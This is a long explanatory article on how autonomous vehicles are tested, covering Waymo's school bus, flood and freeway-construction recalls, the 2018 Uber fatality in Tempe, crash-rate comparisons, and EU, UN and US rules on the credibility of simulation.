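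A simulation could in principle have revealed this fault without realistic images, because a planner that receives a correct list of objects can still make the car drive on. But the simulation would have to run long enough. If a bus takes 30 seconds to load and the test ends after 10, a car that stops but would leave after 15 seconds still passes the test. The recall report does not mention whether Waymo had tested such long stops.

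Waymo instead found the fault by monitoring its fleet on public roads. On September 22, it detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. In October, engineers investigated a rising rate of such events and found the cause. On October 30, Waymo decided to release a correction outside its normal schedule, and it installed the software on all affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. When it filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10, no further repairs were needed because Waymo owns all the cars and had already updated them.

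Waymo attributes 12 citations to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14. In a January statement quoted by Blad, its safety chief said the cars handle thousands of school bus encounters every week. If the number was 3,000 a week, there would have been 21,000 encounters over those seven weeks, or one citation for every 1,750. The failure rate was probably higher, because a car that illegally passes a bus is unlikely to be cited if the bus has no cameras.

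If failures occur in 1 of every 1,750 encounters, a tester would need about 5,200 randomly chosen encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A simulator can run that many in an afternoon. A track crew would need seven months at the pace of the pedestrian tests at GoMentum, which was about 25 runs a day.

### How Waymo tested the fix

The recall report gives almost no detail about the testing. Waymo released the correction "following successful validation", but the report omits the number of scenarios, the standard for passing, and the share of tests that used simulation, a track or real buses. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's safety chief, told KSAT that the company believed the updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

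In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated December 3, NHTSA requires Waymo to describe every test and simulation related to its vehicles passing stopped school buses, including the measures, criteria and results. NHTSA also asks how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to convert a count of violations into a rate. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) gives January 20, 2026, as the deadline for Waymo's answers.

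Waymo worked with real school buses in early December, after the correction. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the Austin district's transport department, offered the company the use of his parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and worked there for four hours, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quotes a company statement that describes the work as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions".

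The interest in light patterns suggests that Waymo was also checking whether its cars recognised the signals, which is a separate problem from the priority rule in the recall. Hafezizadeh complained that there were two or three more violations afterwards. These are not much evidence against the exercise, since engineers need time to turn recordings into new software. Four hours in a parking lot also cover few of the conditions on a real route, such as a low sun behind the bus or a truck hiding half of the bus's lights.

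### Violations after the fix

Waymo reported on November 5 that its updates were in place. On November 20, the district wrote that five violations had occurred since then. Some of those cars may not have received the new software yet, because the installation took until November 17. This does not explain the later violations listed by FOX 7 Austin, three in December and one on January 12, which brought the district's total to 24. Atlanta's count had reached nine by late January.

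The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes a December 19 recording in which a Waymo car slows but does not fully stop as an adult and a child cross in front of it near a school bus. Children were visible in seven of the 22 Austin recordings made by that date.

The violations may have continued partly because the recall dealt with only one cause. The faulty release dates from August 2025, so it cannot explain an incident in Atlanta in May. By late November, the two districts had counted 25 incidents in total, about twice the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault. Some incidents may not have led to a citation, but others probably had different causes.

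The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has since described one such cause. On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car met a school bus that was picking up students on a wide street in Austin. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who can advise the car from an office: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

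The software had stopped the car correctly and sent a sensible question to a human assistant, who gave the wrong answer. A simulation would miss this failure if it modeled only the car or always supplied the right answer. Suppose the cars request help in 1 of 20 encounters with school buses and the assistants are wrong 1% of the time. With 3,000 encounters a week, that would mean one or two wrong answers weekly, however good the driving software was. Testers could measure the assistants' error rate by sending them recorded and simulated scenes during ordinary shifts, without telling them which requests came from a real car.

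### The federal review of the fix

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether Waymo's correction was adequate and what caused the later school bus incidents. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction on November 17, 2025. A Reuters report in The Straits Times also noted this. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, notes that NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential.

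Public counts alone would suggest the opposite, since they show 25 incidents in the two districts by late November and eight more by late January. NHTSA therefore probably knows of many other incidents, perhaps from later months, other cities or Waymo's own records.

The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it, because the later period is much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before November 17. The period from then until the query contains roughly 36 school weeks, and the fleet was growing. If the fleet drove 2 million miles a week before the fix and an average of 3 million after it, it covered 18 million miles in the first period and 108 million in the second. The rate per mile could have fallen by 80%, and there would still have been more incidents after the fix than in those nine weeks. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs the number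 of school bus encounters in each period and the software version in each car.

Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Excluding the summer holidays, that period includes about 20 school weeks. In Austin alone, the district had recorded five violations in the two months after November 20, or about six school weeks. At that rate, there would have been around 17 in 20 weeks, so luck is unlikely to explain why there were none. If Waymo's claim is complete, something improved around March, four months after the correction made under the recall. The cause could have been better software, better instructions for the remote assistants, or a change in where the cars drive during school hours.

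#### Whether human drivers do worse

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, who very often pass school buses illegally. Austin's district used to record 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year and now records a little over 7,000, according to School Transportation News. Waymo's 24 violations equal about 0.3% of 7,000, but they cover only about half a school year, so the comparable figure may be nearer 0.7%. Waymo's cars did better than the average driver only if they made up more than that percentage of the traffic that met those buses. Neither the district's figures nor Waymo's public statements include Waymo's share of that traffic.

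Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation, whereas Waymo received 24. This comparison is unfair as a measure of the violation rate, because one person drives past only a few school buses while a fleet may encounter hundreds in a day. It does show what Pickford expects of a driver after a warning. A person can change their behaviour the next morning, whereas Waymo's engineers took from late September to mid-November to install their first correction.

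### Flooded roads and freeway construction

Two recalls in 2026 concern other hazards. The first followed an incident on April 20, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down and kept going. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles. The affected software goes back to March 2022, so this was a long-standing weakness, whereas the school bus fault came from one bad update.

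Waymo's system detected the water but responded incorrectly, so the document suggests a problem with planning more than perception. The two are hard to separate completely here because cameras and lidar can show water on the road without showing its depth, and a planner that receives only "possible flood" has to decide how much risk to accept. Waymo had included a flooded cul-de-sac among its World Model examples ten weeks earlier. A simulated flood is useful for testing this decision only if engineers also specify that the car must stop, on faster roads as well as in a cul-de-sac.

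The second recall concerns freeway construction zones. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove into construction zones in Phoenix because they did not recognise signs marking closed ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on June 16 it began installing new software. The next day it filed the recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles.

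Waymo says the Bay Area cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. These causes would need different tests. If a car mistook the gap between two cones for an ordinary opening, engineers would need realistic sensor data of cones at freeway speed. If it recognised the closed lane but moved into it to avoid something else, they could test that decision with an object list.

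| Recall | Vehicles | Did the cars recognise the hazard? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Apparently, since they stopped or slowed for the bus | Drove on to avoid blocking the bus |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | They detected water that might be too deep | Slowed down without stopping |
| Freeway construction, June 2026: Phoenix | 3,871 in both places | No, they missed the ramp closure signs | Entered the closed section |
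| Freeway construction, June 2026: Bay Area | | Unclear | Drove between cones into closed lanes |

A software recall covers nearly the whole fleet because all the cars run much the same software, so the number of vehicles recalled doesn't measure how serious the fault is. For the same reason, several cars can fail in the same place on the same day, as five did in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area. The 13 freeway events happened on only three dates.

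This clustering weakens the mileage argument, which relies on miles being independent of each other. If five cars enter the same closed ramp, a tester learns about only one road layout. A fleet can also drive millions of miles without such an event because no ramp on its usual routes is closed in that way, and then have several in one evening.

### The death in Tempe in 2018

The recall reports give causes in a sentence or two. In 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a much more detailed account of an earlier crash, the first in which an automated test car killed a pedestrian. On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV with driving software from the ride-hailing company Uber hit Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. A safety operator was in the driver's seat.

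Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, so she was more than 100 metres away, and hard braking would have stopped it in about 30 metres. But the software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched between unknown object and vehicle several times before it classified her as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

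The changing labels were more dangerous because each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was, and that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would probably continue along that lane. A woman walking across the road at 1.4 metres per second moves 2.8 metres sideways in two seconds, most of the width of a lane, and a simple extrapolation puts her in front of the car. If the software discards those positions after every new label, it treats her each time as a new object with no sideways movement.

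The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay before the car could brake hard, to prevent it from braking for false alarms. After that second, the system was designed to brake fully only if that could still avoid the collision. Otherwise, it would warn the operator and slow the car gradually. The car therefore began to slow only 0.2 seconds before it hit her at 39 mph.

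Even without the delay, the car could not have stopped in time. At 43 mph it covers about 23 metres in 1.2 seconds, and it needs about 26 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². But braking at once would have reduced the impact speed to about 15 mph, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up pressure. A rule that withholds hard braking because it can no longer prevent a collision also prevents this reduction in speed.

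Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its self-driving system was in control, and relied on the operator to intervene. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators.

Uber's car hit a pedestrian its software had already detected, as Cruise's car did with the child-sized dummy. A test that scores each frame separately would have counted many frames before the crash as successful detections of an object. The fault was in how labels, tracking and braking rules worked together over several seconds. To find it, engineers needed a closed-loop test in which a person crosses away from a crosswalk and the software keeps changing its label for that person. Clear simulated images could have hidden the problem,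 because the software might have given the pedestrian the same label throughout.

### Crash rates of the current fleet

The failures of deployed cars should be weighed against their crash rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2026 that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, based on about 50 million miles. The institute does not develop or operate robotaxis, so its report is outside support for Waymo's claims.

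Waymo's own record covers 271.3 million miles by June 2026 and shows 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than its benchmark. In late 2025, NPR quoted reductions of 91% for the same type of crash and 92% for crashes that injured pedestrians. It added that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and Understanding AI supported the company's claim to be safer than human drivers.

The 95% figure is based on only about 3 crashes, so even if the human benchmark is exactly right, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The difference between 91% and 95% is therefore too small to show that the cars became safer in 2026, but the difference from human drivers is far too large to be due to chance.

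The benchmark in such studies is less certain. A robotaxi's sensors record even light contact, while human drivers settle many minor crashes without calling the police. If police records leave out half of the human crashes, a measured reduction of 68% would really be 84%. Other differences can exaggerate the robotaxis' advantage. Waymo's cars are recent models in good repair, whereas human drivers also use old cars without automatic braking. Waymo also decides where and in what weather its cars drive. Researchers can reduce these problems by comparing crashes on the same streets and adjusting for unreported ones, but the adjustments are estimates.

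Serious crashes are easier to compare because few go unreported, but there are not many of them. Minor crashes are more numerous, but comparisons of them are less reliable. Studies of serious crashes and studies of minor ones agree, which is more convincing than either kind would be alone.

The school bus incidents do not count in these crash rates because none ended in a collision, so Waymo can have an excellent crash record and still have a serious problem with school buses. The absence of injuries is only weak reassurance. If 24 violations lead to no injuries, the method behind the rule of three excludes only injury rates above about 12% per violation, which would be intolerably high. Most human drivers who pass a school bus do not hit a child either.

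### What the road record says about simulation

A low crash rate is evidence for the whole process that produced it, which includes simulation, track tests, maps, remote assistance, limits on weather and roads, and people who monitor the fleet and send out corrections. After the flood in April, for example, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood. If no Waymo car drives into deep water for the next year, that may be because none went near any. A year without such an incident would not show that the planning software had learned to stop, or that the simulator can reproduce a flood.

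To measure what simulation alone contributes, a developer would have to release some software with simulated testing and some without, which would be irresponsible. It could more safely look back at which faults it first found in simulation, which on the track, and which on public roads.

Recalls alone can't provide this information, because they include only the faults that testing missed. Suppose a company finds ten faults on public roads in a year. Its simulations may have caught another 990 before release, or none, and the recalls would look the same. A recall also doesn't show why testing missed the fault. Engineers may never have simulated a bus that loads for 30 seconds. They may have simulated one, but with a car that behaved better than the real one. Or they may have seen the simulated car drive on and not counted this as an error. Only the second of these is a reality gap, and Waymo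 doesn't say in its three recall reports which one happened.

A company could check its simulation directly by publishing a simulated failure rate before a release and comparing it with the rate on the road. No robotaxi company appears to have done this for its driverless fleet. Cruise's estimate of one potential collision with a child every 300 million miles was a prediction of this sort, but General Motors ended the service long before its cars had driven far enough to test it. By the rule of three, confirming the estimate with 95% confidence would have taken 900 million miles even if no such collision had occurred.

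More common events could test a simulator much sooner. Suppose a developer predicts from simulation that its cars will illegally pass a stopped school bus in 1 of 100,000 encounters. With 3,000 encounters a week, it should expect about one violation in a 36-week school year. If the prediction is right, the chance of five or more violations is about 1 in 200, so five or more would be strong evidence that the simulation had left something out. The developer would need to write down the prediction before the first car receives the software, then count every violation, including those that no bus camera recorded.

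## What testers report and regulators require

Companies seldom publish how they weigh simulated results before a release, but some of their engineers will discuss it anonymously. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving systems, each for a different company. They were based in Sweden, China, Germany, the UK, Japan and Belgium, and five worked for vehicle manufacturers with more than 10,000 employees.

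### Interviews at nine companies

The interviewees use simulation to test large numbers of scenarios and rare or dangerous situations. They connect real hardware or a real vehicle to the simulation when delays or hardware failures matter. On a track, they can test real sensors in controlled conditions, and on public roads they encounter situations the simulation may not include. They don't always follow this order, because they may return to simulation to test new software. Two interviewees said they move tests into simulation where they can, since physical tests cost more, take longer and can hurt people.

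Interviewees judged a simulator by the purpose of the test. A simulator good enough for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for perception, which they considered particularly difficult to test. Two interviewees said lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour were costly or difficult to simulate faithfully. Interviewees mentioned Gaussian splatting as a way to make simulated scenes more realistic, but said that materials, reflections and objects that change shape remain difficult.

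One engineer said that a network can behave differently after engineers convert it to run on the car's own computer, a problem that better images would not solve. They often have to shrink the network, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits. If this lowers the network's confidence score for a child from 0.51 to 0.49, and the detection threshold is 0.50, the car no longer detects her in that frame. A simulation that runs the original network therefore tests a slightly different detector from the one in the car. The interviewees repeat simulated tests after such changes.

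The testers had no common rule for deciding when they had tested enough. Some compared results with requirements set beforehand, or measured how many kinds of scenario they had covered. Two relied partly on experience when it was unclear whether they had done enough, and two said that time and resources also limited testing. Another criterion was data saturation, meaning that the team had collected enough driving data and the car kept behaving as expected. Like the mileage argument, data saturation provides only weak evidence about rare events.

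One interviewee organises the evidence in diagrams that link each safety claim to the tests behind it, but still finds it hard to define "safe enough" at the top of these diagrams. Song and colleagues report no generally effective solution to this problem or to failures that engineers cannot reproduce.

The researchers already knew seven of the nine interviewees or had met them through earlier industry projects. They relied on what the interviewees told them and did not inspect test records. None of the interviewees was based in the US, where Waymo and Tesla develop their software. Even nine randomly chosen interviews would have a 5% chance of missing a practice that 28% of companies follow. The study is therefore better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

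### What 235 studies measured

Lambertenghi and colleagues searched peer-reviewed research published since 2018 for work on the reality gap. They found 4,195 publications and selected 235 studies that measured the gap or tried to reduce it. A study can count in several rows of this table.

| Subject or type of evidence | Studies |
|---|---|
| Tries to reduce the gap | 179 |
| Concerns perception | 105 |
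| Concerns the realism of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users | 12 |
| Reports safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |
| Reports at least two of four families of measures | 61 |
| Reports all four families | 3 |

The four families are comparisons of sensor data or perception, comparisons of how the car drives, comparisons of vehicle dynamics such as acceleration, and safety outcomes. Only eight of the 34 studies with safety outcomes report a pass rate or how often the driving system had to hand over control.

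The gap in the research is larger than these totals show. Of the 12 studies the survey lists on pedestrian realism, only three report a safety outcome, and none of those three also concerns perception. By the survey's classification, none of the 235 studies combines a realistic pedestrian, the car's perception and a safety outcome, all of which are needed to judge a simulation of a child crossing the road.

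The classification makes the shortage look somewhat worse than it is. The GoMentum study, for example, counts as research on scenarios instead of pedestrian realism, although it used a pedestrian dummy. The survey also searched only one database and left out industry reports without verifiable peer review. But researchers would struggle to fill the gap by reanalysing existing work, because 188 of the studies released no code, data or other materials.

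### Realistic data and matching verdicts

A developer might claim that simulated sensor data closely resemble real data, or that tests have the same result in simulation and on the road. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe how a difference in the data may change the car's behaviour, which may in turn change the test result. Researchers need evidence for both steps.

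The car in the earlier example travels at 17 mph, takes 0.3 seconds to engage its brakes and then slows at 7 m/s². If a child appears 8 metres ahead, the car has 0.21 seconds to spare if it is to stop before reaching her. If she appears 20 metres ahead, it has 1.79 seconds. A simulator that draws her so clearly that the car detects her 0.3 seconds too early gives the wrong result at 8 metres but the right one at 20, even though an image-quality score could be the same in both cases.

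If a simulator update makes the images more realistic and also corrects the brakes, any gain in the accuracy of the collision results may come from the brake correction rather than the images. Engineers can find the cause by changing one thing at a time. For example, they can delay detection in the simulator by 0.3 seconds and check whether the missing collisions appear. The 2025 small-car experiment similarly gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles.

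How much a mismatch matters also depends on whether engineers are looking for faults or approving a release. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend that researchers publish rates of false confidence and false alarms, and separate routine scenarios from those near the line between passing and failing.

### How people judge simulated passes and failures

Even if simulated and real tests always give the same verdict, that verdict can be wrong if the pass criterion is poor. Many tests of lane-keeping software fail a car only if it leaves its lane. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a simulated car that ran a red light but passed because it stayed in its lane.

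In one study, 50 people watched simulated drives in BeamNG and CARLA, on a screen and through a virtual-reality headset, and rated each drive from very unsafe to very safe. On average, they rated drives that passed the lane test as safer than those that failed. They rated failed drives with obstacles as less safe than failed drives without them, but obstacles made no statistically significant difference to the ratings of passed drives. People also felt safer when they could control the car's speed with a keyboard, although they could not steer.

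These results support the lane criterion for simple lane-keeping tests, but the evidence is narrow. Participants rated only two generated test cases, one with obstacles and one without, in various views and simulators. The statistical test treats ratings as independent, although each person gave many, so the very small p-values overstate the certainty. The drives also did not include children crossing the road.

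For a child crossing, the pass criterion matters more than whether the simulation and track results agree. If the car stops 10 centimetres from the child in both tests, the results match and show no collision, but stopping that close is hardly safe. Testers could also require a minimum distance from the child and a lower speed past the parked SUV before she appears.

Participants' comments also show why people are unreliable judges of a simulator. Birchler and colleagues sorted the comments on realism and found that the largest group, 46 comments, was about how the surroundings and objects looked. Only ten were about whether cars followed traffic rules and common sense. Someone who approves a simulator after watching its videos may also focus mostly on how the street looks, which is a poor guide to how a detector will respond.

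### The EU's credibility assessment

In the European Union, manufacturers can use simulation as evidence when they apply for approval of a fully automated vehicle, but they have to show that the simulation is credible. An annex to Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 bases credibility on five properties: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the purpose. The manufacturer then has to document five factors that affect these properties. The table applies these factors to a simulated test in which a child runs out from behind an SUV.

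| Factor | What the manufacturer has to show | Example for the child crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Management | How it controls versions and changes | Which version of the simulator and driving software produced the result |
| Experience and expertise | That the organisation and team are competent to build and use the simulation | Whether the team would notice that a simulated child stands slightly above the road |
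| Analysis and description | The purpose, assumptions, limits and importance of the simulation | That the simulator has only 12 child models, none in a wheelchair |
| Origin of the data | Where the inputs came from and how good they are | How the team measured the infrared reflectivity of children's coats |
| Verification, validation and uncertainty | That the code works, that results match reality and how far they may be off | How the simulated and real cars' detection and braking times compare |

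The importance of the simulation depends on how much the approval relies on it and how badly someone could be hurt if it is wrong. An error in simulating a child crossing the road could lead to severe injury, so a manufacturer that relies on simulation instead of track tests for this case needs especially strong evidence that the simulation is accurate.

To validate a simulation, the manufacturer compares its results with those of physical tests. It can do this for separate parts, such as the camera model or the brakes, and for the whole system. Suitable measures include how often the software detects an object, the car's speed over time, and when the car starts to brake. The manufacturer chooses the measures and sets how accurate the simulation must be.

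It also has to estimate the uncertainty of the simulated results and add a safety margin. Suppose a team stages 30 crossings with a dummy at 20 mph and repeats each in simulation. The simulated car detects the dummy 0.10 seconds earlier on average, with a standard deviation of 0.08 seconds. The team could set the margin at the average plus two standard deviations, or 0.26 seconds. The car travels 2.3 metres in that time, so the simulated car would have to stop at least that far short of the child to pass.

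This margin covers ordinary variation but not the rare case where the detector misses a child completely. If the detector fails to recognise 1 child in 50 because of an unusual coat, there is a 55% chance that all 30 crossings look normal. The team would then calculate a margin of 0.26 seconds, even though the fault can delay braking until the collision.

The United Nations' guidelines for validating automated driving contain a similar framework, but it is not binding. As Lambertenghi and colleagues note, they recommend comparing virtual and physical tests, and justifying any use of the simulator beyond the conditions compared. A manufacturer that has compared braking at 15 and 25 mph can easily justify simulating it at 20 mph. Daytime comparisons provide much less support for simulating a night test, because headlights change how coats and reflective strips look.

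### The UN regulation of June 2026

On June 24, 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The forum adopted two legal texts because countries use two systems for certifying vehicles. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle before sale. The Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

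Both texts rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the January draft, contrasts this approach with setting a single performance figure. According to *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers also need a safety management system, evidence from virtual, track and road tests, and monitoring after the vehicles enter service.

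Negotiators added a paragraph on simulation shortly before the vote. It requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, according to GlobalAutoRegs. For the child crossing, a manufacturer might have to write that it has never compared its simulated lidar with real lidar on wet clothing. An assessor, who might not otherwise know that the comparison was missing, could then ask for a track test with a wet dummy. But manufacturers can report only the limitations they know about.

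The regulation's practical effect was still hard to judge in late 2026. UN Regulation 185 cannot enter into force until at least six months after the UN notifies its members, so the earliest possible date is late December 2026. Guidance on interpreting both texts was still a proposal, with a revised version due at a meeting on September 14–18, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Without this guidance, two authorities could accept very different evidence for the same claim. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs as well as motor sport, also urged caution. In its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, advocacy director Stefano Ammirati called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

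The UN forum also has a working group on artificial intelligence. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group is defining terms, listing uses of AI in vehicles and preparing a reference document for June 2027. Other discussions concern whether manufacturers should be able to replace physical tests with virtual ones under more UN vehicle rules. A proposal by Britain and the European Commission to allow this draws on UN Regulation 185, so how authorities handle simulation for automated driving may also influence tests of other vehicle systems.

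### The position in the United States

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the US, the EU, China, Japan, the UK and seven other parties voted for the Global Technical Regulation, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. Under the treaty, a country that votes in favour has to put the regulation through its own rule-making process but does not have to adopt it. The vote therefore did not make the regulation's simulation requirements part of US law.

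US manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which include no general driving test for an ADS and no credibility assessment for simulators. NHTSA can investigate a defect and require a recall after a vehicle is on the road. In the school bus investigation, for example, it asked Waymo about its simulations only after the cars had driven past the buses. The EU requires such information before approval. States can add their own conditions for operating permits.

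The US approach lets companies change their software and tests without waiting for federal approval, but it gives the public less assurance that anyone outside a company has checked its simulator before a release. Investigators can obtain more detail than an approval file contains, but only on questions that a crash or violation has already raised.

### Standards for learned components

Industry standards add details that the vehicle regulations leave open. They are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

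ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car has broken, such as a detector that works as designed but misses a child in a dark coat. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this kind of reasoning to machine learning in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for learned components, collecting and checking training data, testing, and monitoring in service.

No written specification defines "child" for a learned detector, but written requirements for its data partly solve this problem. A company can require its data to include children under 1.2 metres tall, children in wheelchairs and children with only their legs visible. A reviewer can then find missing groups by comparing the data with the list. The reviewer still can't be sure that the list is complete, or that a network trained on that data will recognise a child it hasn't seen before.

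UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a US standard for the safety case of an autonomous product. Philip Koopman led its development. The standard lists topics the safety case must address, including machine learning and the trustworthiness of simulation. It also requires measurements that can show when a claim in the safety case has become false. In the earlier example, the safety case depends on the system detecting a child no more than 0.26 seconds earlier in simulation than on the road. The company could check this by replaying encounters from its fleet in simulation and comparing the detection times. If the difference often exceeds 0.26 seconds, the company has to revise the margin or stop relying on those simulations.

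Neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor UL 4600 specifies how large the perception gap may be. A project at ASAM, a standards body for vehicle development, aims to let companies exchange information about simulation quality, but Lambertenghi and colleagues list it as unfinished. A common format would make simulators easier to compare, but it would not set a passing standard.

### A numerical limit or a safety case

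None of these regulations or standards appears to set a numerical limit on the perception gap. The EU regulation gives an indicative target for the whole system of 1 death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, this is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, less than half the 2013 US rate. But the target does not specify how accurate a simulated camera must be. Euro NCAP's 2 km/h tolerance between predicted and measured impact speeds is closer to a limit on the reality gap, though it applies to a consumer rating.

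Regulators have good reasons to leave the limit to the safety case. The same 0.3-second error changes the verdict when the child is 8 metres away but not when the child is 20 metres away. A company with lidar may tolerate poor simulated camera images that would invalidate a test of a camera-only car. If a regulator set a limit on image similarity, companies would have an incentive to improve that score even if their detectors became no more reliable in simulation. A fixed number could also become outdated soon after the regulator adopted it.

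The main objection is that the manufacturer chooses the measure, the scenarios and the limit, and has a commercial interest in passing. An assessor may lack the data or expertise to challenge those choices, especially if the simulator and the detector are both large neural networks. Two manufacturers can also base the same claim on very different evidence. One of Song's interviewees complained that developers rarely publish comparable results, sensor configurations or test procedures, so even specialists cannot compare companies.

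The case against a numerical limit is strongest for image scores and much weaker for pass/fail verdicts. A regulator could require, for a named set of child-crossing tests, that the real car fail fewer than 1 in 100 of the tests it passes in simulation. This limit would apply equally to cameras, lidar, modular systems and end-to-end systems. To show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit, a manufacturer would have to repeat about 300 simulated passes on a track without a failure. At GoMentum's pace of 25 runs a day, that would take 12 days.

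The regulator would also have to choose the scenarios, because even a poor simulator would meet the limit if the crossings were easy. The assessor could draw the 300 at random from a much larger set that includes night driving, small children and unusual clothing, and keep the selection secret until the simulated results were in. The safety case would still have to cover whatever a dummy on a track cannot reproduce, such as a child who sees the car and turns back.
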